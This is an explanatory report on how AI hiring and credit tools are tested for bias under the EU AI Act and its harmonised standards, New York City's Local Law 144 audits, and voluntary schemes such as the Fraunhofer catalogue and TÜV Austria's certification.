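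The original AI Act gave such a ground only to providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A bank could therefore rely on it to test the CV tool on its own applicants. The article is in a chapter of the Act that already applies, so organisations can start testing before December 2027.

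The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to correct the bias, and must record why it needed the sensitive data. It must limit reuse, control who has access, and use strong safeguards such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. No other party may receive or access the data. The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

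Two of these conditions protect applicants, who have good reason not to want records of their religion or health passed between companies, but they could also make good testing harder. If the provider deletes the data after correcting a bias, it will need new data to check whether the bias has returned. If no other party may have access to the data, an outside auditor may be unable to repeat the test and may have to rely on the provider's results.

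Even with Article 4a, if the bank has never asked applicants about their ethnic origin, it will have to ask them or find a reliable way to estimate group differences. The article states that it doesn't oblige deployers to look for bias, or oblige anyone to look for it in systems that aren't high-risk. A bank can therefore decide not to compare ethnic groups without breaching Article 4a, although discrimination law still applies.

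### Internal control and notified bodies

Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment and credit, the provider does so itself under the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It must check that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that the system described in the technical documentation meets the requirements, and that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. The provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking, in digital form if necessary, and in most cases registers the system in the EU database.

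Nobody outside the company has to see the CV tool during this procedure, and the procedure doesn't produce a certificate. Any certificate the seller has from an outside body comes from a voluntary scheme. The CE marking shows that the provider takes legal responsibility for the tool's compliance. It rests on the provider's own declaration, called a first-party declaration in conformity assessment.

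The other procedure, in Annex VII, involves a notified body, which is an outside assessor designated by an EU state. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can require one. These systems identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics, or infer their emotions. The provider can choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

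| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | The provider checks its own | The notified body assesses it and returns for periodic audits |
| Technical documentation | The provider examines it | The notified body examines it |
| Tests | The provider runs them | The notified body can demand more tests, and runs its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory |
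| Training and test data | No outside access required before sale | Full access where relevant and necessary |
| The trained model | No outside access required before sale | Access as a last resort, on a reasoned request |
| Result | The provider's declaration | A certificate for up to four years, and the provider's declaration |

A notified body can therefore do much more than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor. If a provider of face-recognition software reports equal error rates for all ethnic groups, the notified body can examine the test images, ask for a larger sample of one group and, if still not satisfied, run the test itself. If the training data doesn't meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. The notified body can also run more tests during later audits.

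Even if a notified body assessed the CV tool, it would have to decide whether the provider's minimum impact ratio was appropriate without a number in the Act to guide it. Suppose the provider sets the minimum at 0.75 and measures 0.77 for women. Under internal control, the provider files the result and sells the tool. A notified body could check whether the 0.77 was correct and ask the provider to defend its choice of 0.75.

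The EU chose internal control for most listed uses partly because certifiers had little experience of assessing risks to fundamental rights. The Act's preamble calls this suitable for an initial phase, and the Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to the other listed areas. Self-assessment is also common in EU product law, which relies on authorities to check products after they go on sale.

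Those authorities can obtain a high-risk system's documentation and data, order corrections and remove the system from the market. A provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies. Under the Digital Omnibus, bodies that enforce equality law can get documentation through the market surveillance authority. But an authority might not act until the tool has screened thousands of applicants, and the deterrent effect depends on how many systems it has the staff to examine.

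The provider must keep the technical documentation for authorities but need not give it to every customer, so the bank may not see it. The bank will receive the instructions for use, which state the system's accuracy. If it also wants the bias tests, their limits and the reasons for those limits, it should ask for them in the contract.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For a system that continues to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider defined them at the initial assessment and described them in the documentation. A provider might, for example, specify how the tool may adjust its weights and which tests it must still pass. The bank should ask which changes the provider has defined, since the tool may change considerably under a single declaration of conformity.

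AI in a regulated product goes through that product's existing assessment procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added. The Digital Omnibus clarifies that a manufacturer doesn't need a notified body just because its product contains high-risk AI. If the law covering the product allows self-assessment for manufacturers that follow harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so, provided it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system.

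### When the rules apply

The requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The EU postponed them because the standards were late and many member states had not yet set up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act requires.

The Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. According to the preamble of the European Union's amending regulation, a system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model is on the market. If the provider lawfully sells one copy of the CV tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the tool without a conformity assessment as long as the design stays the same. The bank could then buy a CV tool in 2029 that lawfully has no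 CE marking under the Act.

It may be hard to say when the design of software has changed significantly. Replacing the underlying language model probably counts, and correcting a spelling mistake on a screen does not, but a provider and an authority could easily disagree about retraining on new data. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

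Notified bodies also have a transition period. Those that already assess products such as medical devices can assess the AI in them under certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. One of the codes that define what each body may assess covers emerging technologies, including agentic AI. This code records a body's competence and doesn't require outside assessment of every AI agent.

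### What the harmonised standards settle

Words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" leave providers unsure what to do, and harmonised standards are supposed to make them more concrete. CEN, CENELEC or the telecommunications body ETSI write these European standards at the European Commission's request. Providers don't have to follow them, but if a provider follows one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission says this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

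| Standard | Subject | Stage in December 2026 | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management (Article 17) | Published, and cited in the Official Journal | The provider, according to the 2025 public draft |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Draft dated May 2026 | The provider |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Draft dated November 2026 | The public summary mentions no fixed limit |

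EN 18286 is the furthest advanced standard. The national standards bodies' formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced on 30 July that EN 18286 was the first published standard to support the Act. Its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, in Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard can therefore now give a presumption of conformity.

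A provider that follows EN 18286 can rely on the presumption of conformity only for the quality management duties the standard covers. Following the standard isn't enough to show that the CV tool's data is representative or its accuracy appropriate.

The freely available draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), defines quality as meeting the applicable regulatory requirements, and distinguishes this from the concept in ISO 9001, which includes customers' expectations. The draft requires the provider to plan its tests and set numerical limits for them. This is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, where the control on testing is optional. But the draft doesn't specify the limits, so the provider of the CV tool can't use it to determine whether an impact ratio of 0.75 is good enough.

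The draft also suggests ways to verify that measures to protect fundamental rights work. A provider can consult the people the system might affect or organisations that represent them, test the measures in real conditions, have a team of independent experts review them, or consult bodies that enforce rights. For the CV tool, a disability organisation might notice that applicants who attended special schools get low scores. But these suggestions are in a note to a definition, and the annex on consultation is informative, so neither requires the provider to consult anyone.

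The Commission requested a new standard because it considered that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act's. According to a comparison by BSI (2026), which sells standards and certification, neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 has an equivalent to the Act's duties to report serious incidents and communicate with authorities, and the controls on data in ISO/IEC 42001 are optional. A provider that holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must therefore do more to comply with the Act.

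The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, treats limits similarly. According to its scope, which the Greek standards body ELOT published in *AI Risk Management*, it requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The sample of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is dated May 2026 and is still a draft.

This wording closely resembles ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. The approach makes sense in medicine, where a risk that is intolerable in a thermometer may be worth taking with a heart valve. But the patient who accepts the risk of a heart valve usually also gets the benefit. With a CV tool, the employer saves time while a wrongly rejected applicant bears the loss. A provider that weighs that benefit against that loss has a commercial interest in the result, which strengthens the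 case for someone else to check its criteria.

Less is public about prEN 18283, the draft standard on bias. Its scope, published by CEN-CENELEC, covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, whether it comes from data or from choices in designing the algorithm. This includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". That phrase does not mention job applicants, which could worry them, because a provider and a bank might both be content with a hiring tool that favours graduates of a few expensive universities.

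However, the scope "includes" such bias, so other kinds may also count, and it places the work in the context of the AI Act. Article 10 of the Act refers to discrimination that EU law prohibits, whether or not a company wants to avoid it, so a provider couldn't make an unlawful difference lawful by leaving it out of the specification. The scope's wording matters more for differences that are unfair but not clearly illegal.

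Several other standards are still to come. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC are also preparing a technical report on how the standards fit together. Until the EU has cited standards for data, accuracy and the other requirements on the system, a provider can use the drafts as guidance but must show compliance without a presumption of conformity.

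### The dispute over standards bodies

The EU has long let standards bodies fill in the details of product law. Few people object when engineers write down how to test the weight a lift cable can hold, but having them write rules about discrimination is more controversial. *Standardised bias?*, an article in a policy journal, objects to leaving AI bias to European standards bodies on grounds of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights.

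It is hard to write a standard for discrimination because discrimination depends on context. A fitness test that excludes more women than men may be justified for firefighters but not for clerks. Courts look at the employer's reasons and at whether a less harmful method was available, which a ratio of pass rates can't capture. A standard that set an acceptable ratio could approve some unlawful tools and reject some lawful ones.

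CEN and CENELEC have a legitimacy problem because they are private organisations. Voters can't remove the people who write their standards, and a large software company can more easily pay an expert to attend years of meetings than a group representing job applicants can. If following the standards gives a presumption of conformity, the experts' choices have legal effects on people who had no part in them.

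Limited access adds to this problem, because standards are usually for sale and the working papers are often closed. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the process. The group wanted the committees to publish their minutes and working documents, and the Commission to improve the balance of interests represented. In April 2026, the Ombudsman asked to meet the Commission to discuss whether it could legally require more openness (Anjinho, 2026). Her letter referred to a March 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing certain harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

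The Commission defends standards mainly on the grounds of expertise and legal certainty. A small company that makes CV tools may have no lawyer to interpret "appropriate", but its engineers can follow a procedure. The Commission also says that CEN and CENELEC's committee includes experts from society and academia as well as industry. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers, and the Commission reviews each standard against the Act before deciding whether to cite it. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the European consumer organisation ANEC took part in work on EN 18286 from the beginning.

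In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman largely accepted the Commission's account of the process and found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of the standards was meaningful. But she encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. Her decision concerns how the Commission supervised the work, not whether a standard is a suitable place to decide how much inequality in hiring is acceptable.

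Defenders can also point out, correctly, that standards are easier to revise than legislation and that nobody has to use them. But a provider that departs from a cited standard loses the presumption of conformity and has to show by other means that it complies, so many providers will probably follow the standard even where they could do better. The presumption also gives limited legal certainty because it concerns only the AI Act, and an applicant who sues for discrimination can still ask a court to examine what the tool did.

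The texts that are public so far also give only partial support to the criticism that standards bodies are deciding questions of fundamental rights. Under the draft of EN 18286 and the scope of prEN 18228, providers set limits and choose the figures themselves. This avoids applying one crude number to every job and country, but it moves the decision from a committee with many members to a single company that wants to sell its product. Publishing the committee's minutes would not show the bank or its applicants what limit that company chose.

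The EU could keep the flexibility and still make these decisions easier to challenge. A standard could require providers to publish their limits, explain them and report the views of the groups most likely to be disadvantaged. The Commission can also, under certain conditions, adopt common specifications where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, and it could use them to set minimum levels for particular uses. Under either approach, somebody would still have to defend a number, such as the 0.75 for the CV tool, but people outside the company could dispute it before the tool started rejecting applicants.

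## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

Under the EU AI Act, the company that sells a CV-ranking tool can test it for bias without publishing the results. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 5 July 2023, instead requires employers that use such a tool to have an independent auditor calculate how it treats different groups, and to publish the figures. It was the first law in the world to make bias audits of commercial hiring software compulsory. But few employers have published an audit, and the law lets them keep using a tool whatever the audit shows.

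### Which tools the law covers

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains what the law covers. The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or a promotion. These tools use machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview someone. The law does not cover software that only transcribes an interview or converts a CV from one format to another.

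The tool must also "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the department's rule, it does so only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from human judgment or other factors.

Suppose the bank uses its CV tool to hire for its New York office. If it gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, and an interview and a written test 30% each, the law applies. If it gives the score 30% and the other two 35% each, it can argue that the law doesn't apply, although the software is the same and may be equally biased. That argument is weaker if recruiters open only the 50 highest-ranked CVs out of 1,000, because the bank has arguably relied on the score alone to reject the other 950 applicants.

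### The auditor and the published results

The auditor must be able to exercise objective and impartial judgement, and must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The rule doesn't require the auditor to be accredited.

An employer may not use a tool if its last bias audit is more than a year old. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website, with the date of the audit and the date it began using the tool. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios. It must stay online for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

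Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative selection process if there is one, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

### How auditors calculate the figures

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The auditor does this separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, using the categories in which employers already report their staff to the federal government. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, a full audit has 23 impact ratios. These are some of the figures from the department's own worked example:

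| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.877 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The tool selected men and women at almost the same rate, but the combined categories show that it selected white men noticeably more often than Black men. The only ratio below the four-fifths guideline of 0.8 is for 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. If the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90. The 95% interval for their ratio runs from about 0.44 to 1.40, but the rule doesn't require auditors to publish intervals.

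The auditor could also have left that ratio out. The rule lets auditors omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they explain why and still give the group's size and selection rate. Readers can then calculate the ratio themselves, though few job applicants will know how.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates what share of each group scored above it. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by the highest share for any group. In the department's second example, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men. The ratio for Asian women is therefore 0.33, but the rule would not stop the employer from using the tool.

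Employers rarely interview everyone who scores above the median. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply to the bank, and half of each group scores above the median. The published impact ratio is 1.00. But if the bank interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of them are men, the selection rates are 2% for women and 8% for men, so the impact ratio at the bank's actual cut-off is 0.25.

Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning data from real use of the tool. They can combine data from several employers, and an employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit (the rule doesn't define the phrase), the auditor can use test data but must explain how that data was produced. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that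 the auditor also decides how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### What the audit leaves out

The law doesn't set a pass mark or require an employer to correct a poor result. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different city body, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's own anti-discrimination law.

The audit doesn't cover age or disability, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could still have excellent published ratios. It also doesn't measure accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.00 for every large group, even though its choices would be unrelated to who could do the job.

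### What researchers found

Early on, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found published results from only five companies. *Null Compliance*, by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), provided the first systematic count. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, and the employers' pages on two job sites, as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and did not apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

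| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The researchers drew the sample mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. They also included employers they already knew had published an audit, which may have raised the count.

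Wright and colleagues do not conclude that the other 373 employers broke the law, because outsiders can't tell why an employer has no published audit. The researchers call this "null compliance". The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. It may also be waiting for an auditor, have hidden the report in an obscure part of its website, or be withholding a bad result.

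The 18 employers posted 13 different reports between them, because some posted the same report as their vendor. Nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8.

A later study found low ratios more widely. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The two studies' findings are compatible because the earlier one counted individual ratios, whereas one low ratio among 23 is enough to put an audit in the 53%. All the low ratios involved race or a combination of race and sex, so a bank that tested its CV tool only for sex would have missed them.

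Even these figures may be unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the department's first example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, giving an impact ratio of 0.84, but it also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the ratio would be 0.51 (170/640 divided by the white selection rate of 412/797). If it selected them all instead, the ratio would be 1.27.

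Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the published audits that gave the number of missing records. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belong to one group, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. That case is unlikely, and the share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others.

### Whether the results are comparable

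There is a good case for a narrow test. If auditors could choose their own measures, each vendor could look for one that made its tool look fair. A fixed formula with fixed categories should let applicants, buyers and researchers compare tools, and it is definite enough for software to do much of the auditing. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a program that their audit firm, Eticas, built to do this. They regard the law's tests as a minimum. If the city had waited for agreement on a complete test of fairness, it might still have no published figures.

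In practice, the published numbers are less comparable than the formula suggests. Auditors are supposed to divide by the highest rate, so no impact ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. If one auditor allows a small group with a very high selection rate to serve as the comparison and another doesn't, they will report different ratios for the same tool.

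The type of data varied too. About three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest were unclear. One audit relied on scores from a random-number generator, which can't show how the tool treats real applicants. Several employers using tools from the vendor HireVue posted reports that seemed to share the same underlying results. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report.

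The defence therefore supports prescribing a formula more than relying on the figures published so far. The city could fix some of these problems without designing a new test by specifying the comparison group, requiring a version number for each tool, and collecting the reports in one place, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. The bank can use two vendors' New York audits to compare their tools only if both audits used the same comparison group and covered similar applicants.

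### Why so few employers have published an audit

The best-documented explanation is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes the decision as essentially up to companies. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey by Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, but nobody outside the companies could check how much weight they gave to a hiring tool's score.

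Some employers may also be withholding audits. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people in the audit industry for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024). According to Wright and colleagues, several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Interviewees also said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below the four-fifths guideline. If employers are withholding audits of those tools, that could help explain why so few of the ratios in the early reports were low. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

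An employer's lawyers could rationally give such advice. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one violation a day. A published ratio of 0.7 could help rejected applicants bring a discrimination case that costs much more. The federal decision to rescind the four-fifths guideline may reduce the fear of government action, but applicants can still sue. The interviews show that some employers withhold audits, but not how many.

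A third possibility is that fewer employers now use these tools in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using them even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. If this is common, the law is changing employers' behaviour in a way that can't be measured by counting audits. It doesn't follow that hiring has become fairer, because nobody has to publish the same figures for human recruiters.

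More than one of these explanations could be true, and the available counts can't show how much each contributes. Weak enforcement makes the first two more likely, because an employer that too readily decides it is exempt, or hides a bad result, is unlikely to be found out.

### Enforcement up to the end of 2026

The city has relied on complaints to enforce the law, but rejected applicants seldom know that a tool was involved, let alone how much weight it had. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. She said the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law, and she described its approach as "education-first". When Gerchick and colleagues published their study that June, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

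In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same set and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

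DLA Piper reports that the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration could show what a tool produces, but the department would need hiring records to learn how recruiters used the score.

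Local Law 144 was still in effect in August 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees. It uses the definition in Local Law 144 but does not change employers' audit duties.

The department itself has changed more. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that he emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI in a speech that autumn. By November, the department had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The article advises companies to list the automated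 hiring tools they use. More staff will help the department find missing reports, but to penalise an employer that says its tool isn't covered, it would still have to prove how much the tool's score counted in the hiring decision.

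## Which voluntary schemes test a system for bias?

New York's compulsory audits measure selection rates and have no pass mark. Several voluntary schemes go further and examine an AI system's errors, data and intended use. They include the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalog from Germany, TÜV Austria's TRUSTED AI certificate and an Indian standard for assessing fairness. None of the three sets a single limit on bias for all systems, so what a pass means depends on the limits chosen for each one. In the best-documented example, three Austrian researchers assessed their own software, which passed on fairness although it was wrong about most people aged 70 and over.

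### How the Fraunhofer catalogue works

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each, the assessor first rates the harm a failure could cause as low, medium or high. For fairness, automated lending counts as high, suggesting names for faces in a photo as medium, and predicting when a machine will break down as low. The assessor can skip any dimension rated low, but reliability always counts as at least medium.

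For the other dimensions, the developer lists the risks and decides how to measure them. Under fairness, the developer names the groups that the system might disadvantage, chooses a metric and sets a target interval for the result. The catalogue offers 19 definitions of fairness, including equal selection rates and equal error rates, and a developer who prefers another definition has to justify it. The developer then uses documents, test reports and descriptions of procedures to argue that the system meets the targets.

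The catalogue sets no fixed limits because it has to cover every kind of AI application, and a limit that suits one could be too lax or too strict for another. If a system misses a target, it does not automatically fail. The assessor records the shortfall and later judges whether the remaining risk is negligible, acceptable or unacceptable. A shortfall can be acceptable if it is reasonably small and a conflict between dimensions makes it unavoidable, for example when closing a gap between groups would reduce accuracy.

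An expert can use the catalogue to review the developer's documentation, or can run separate tests, which Poretschkin and colleagues say gives more assurance. A system can also get a positive result before anyone has used it, because the assessor may only have to judge whether the planned monitoring would be sufficient. If a seller tells the bank that its loan scorer "passed a Fraunhofer assessment", the bank needs to know who carried out the assessment and whether they tested the scorer or only reviewed the documentation.

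### An assessment of emotion-recognition software

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) applies the catalogue to software from RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expression. The software classifies webcam images as anger, fear, calm or surprise. The EU AI Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk, although the worst likely outcome here is that a visitor sees the wrong scene. Development of the original software had stopped, so the researchers rebuilt it as a baseline, assessed it and then improved it.

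The baseline classified 53.88% of the validation images correctly, about twice what random guessing would achieve with four choices. But its average confidence, the probability it gave to its chosen emotion, was only about 27%, even when the answer was right. A model that considered all four emotions equally likely would have a confidence of 25%. The baseline's entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probabilities more evenly, was 1.38, and the maximum for four choices is ln 4, or about 1.386.

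The earlier documentation reported accuracy, which hid this problem. Autischer and colleagues concluded that the model was not dependable. The confidence of 27% shows that its confidence scores were almost useless, so an organisation couldn't have used them to decide which doubtful cases to send to a person. It doesn't show that the model was guessing, since its answers were right much more than 27% of the time.

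The baseline also had no records of the sex, race or age of the people in its 20,940 images, so nobody could test it for bias. The researchers used a program called FairFace to estimate these characteristics and found that white faces greatly outnumbered others. The estimates made it possible to compare groups, but the measured gaps will be less accurate if FairFace misjudges some groups more often than others.

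For the improved version, the researchers added a third set of images, used a much larger model, and trained it on simulated blur, poor lighting and head coverings.

| | Baseline | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not measured | 69.78% and 66.22% |
| Largest gap between racial groups | Not measured | 7.85 points |
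| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not measured | 45.61% |

The two accuracy figures come from different images, so the 14-point rise is not an exact measure of the improvement. Autischer and colleagues present the higher confidence as a sign of more decisive classification, but the improved version's average confidence is about 79%, while its accuracy is 68%. If both figures come from the same images, the model is now overconfident. A rule that sent only low-confidence cases to a person would then let more mistakes through than the scores suggest.

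### What it meant to pass

The improved version passed on reliability because its accuracy of 68.19% exceeded the 60% minimum. The paper gives no reason for choosing 60%. Accuracy on blurred images was only 54.89%, but the researchers accepted this because the people running the installation can control how sharp the images are.

The version also passed on fairness. It was right for nearly 70% of white people, 67% of Asian people and 62% of African-American people. The researchers described the largest gap, 7.85 points, as within an acceptable range, but the paper doesn't give the range, so a reader can't tell whether a gap of 10 or 15 points would have failed. Under the catalogue, developers should set a target interval and justify it in detail.

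Age made a larger difference. Accuracy was above 68% for people under 70, and at least 22 points lower for people aged 70 and over. The researchers left this gap as it was because they couldn't find more training images of older people, and because older people were not the installation's main audience. The shortage of images explains the gap but doesn't justify accepting it. The argument about audience is reasonable for an art exhibit, where a mistake does visitors little harm.

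That argument depends entirely on the software's intended purpose. If a care home bought the same software to alert staff when residents looked frightened, the model and its error rates would be unchanged, but most of the people being monitored would be those for whom it works least well. Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that, in other settings, developers would have to resolve the problem before certification, but a care home that saw only the words "passed for fairness" would not know this.

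The researchers ran out of time, so they assessed only fairness and reliability, although other dimensions also carried a medium risk. They did not assess autonomy and control, so the result provides no evidence that the software can be trusted to act without a person. They note that they were judging their own system and that the result does not establish compliance with the AI Act. Forster and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, later described the catalogue as useful for organising an assessment but heavy on documentation.

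Even so, the exercise did more than produce a favourable report, because the researchers had to find out whom the images showed. Their tests also revealed a weakness that the existing documents did not mention. The researchers published the 45.61% figure, so other people can disagree with their decision to accept it.

### TÜV Austria's TRUSTED AI certificate

TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, certifies machine-learning systems for a defined use. According to TÜV AUSTRIA's *Solution*, the scheme's web page, auditors read the documentation, interview staff, inspect the model and related files, and check how well the system resists manipulation. They return every year and recertify the system after three years. The scheme accepts only systems based on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. A loan scorer could qualify, but a general-purpose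 chatbot probably couldn't.

Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*. Several of them work for TÜV Austria or for TRUSTIFAI, its joint venture with a university and a software research centre. The method starts with a precise description of where the system will work, what inputs it needs, and how a tester should draw a sample. How the tester samples can change what a result means. In their example, a system looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. In a random sample, it could reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the tester took equal numbers of each colour, the system would have to judge at least 60% of the red parts correctly to reach 80% accuracy.

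The same calculation applies to people. If 20% of a bank's applicants are self-employed, a scorer could be wrong about all of them and still be 80% accurate overall.

The next step is to set minimum performance requirements before testing the system. These can include limits on differences between groups. A statistical test must then show that the system's true performance is above the minimum, allowing for chance. If the minimum accuracy is 90%, a system that classifies 94 of 100 cases correctly does not pass, because a system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well about 12% of the time. A system that classifies 188 of 200 correctly has the same 94% score but passes, because the corresponding chance is about 3%, below the usual limit of 5%. This is stricter than ISO/IEC's invented examples for bias, which do not account for sampling error.

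Under TÜV Austria's scheme, the requirements for each system come from its business purpose, the law and an analysis of its risks. There is no general figure for an acceptable gap between groups. The developer's willingness to accept risk affects how strict the statistical test is. For fairness, the developer must also justify any method used to reduce a gap and assess its effect.

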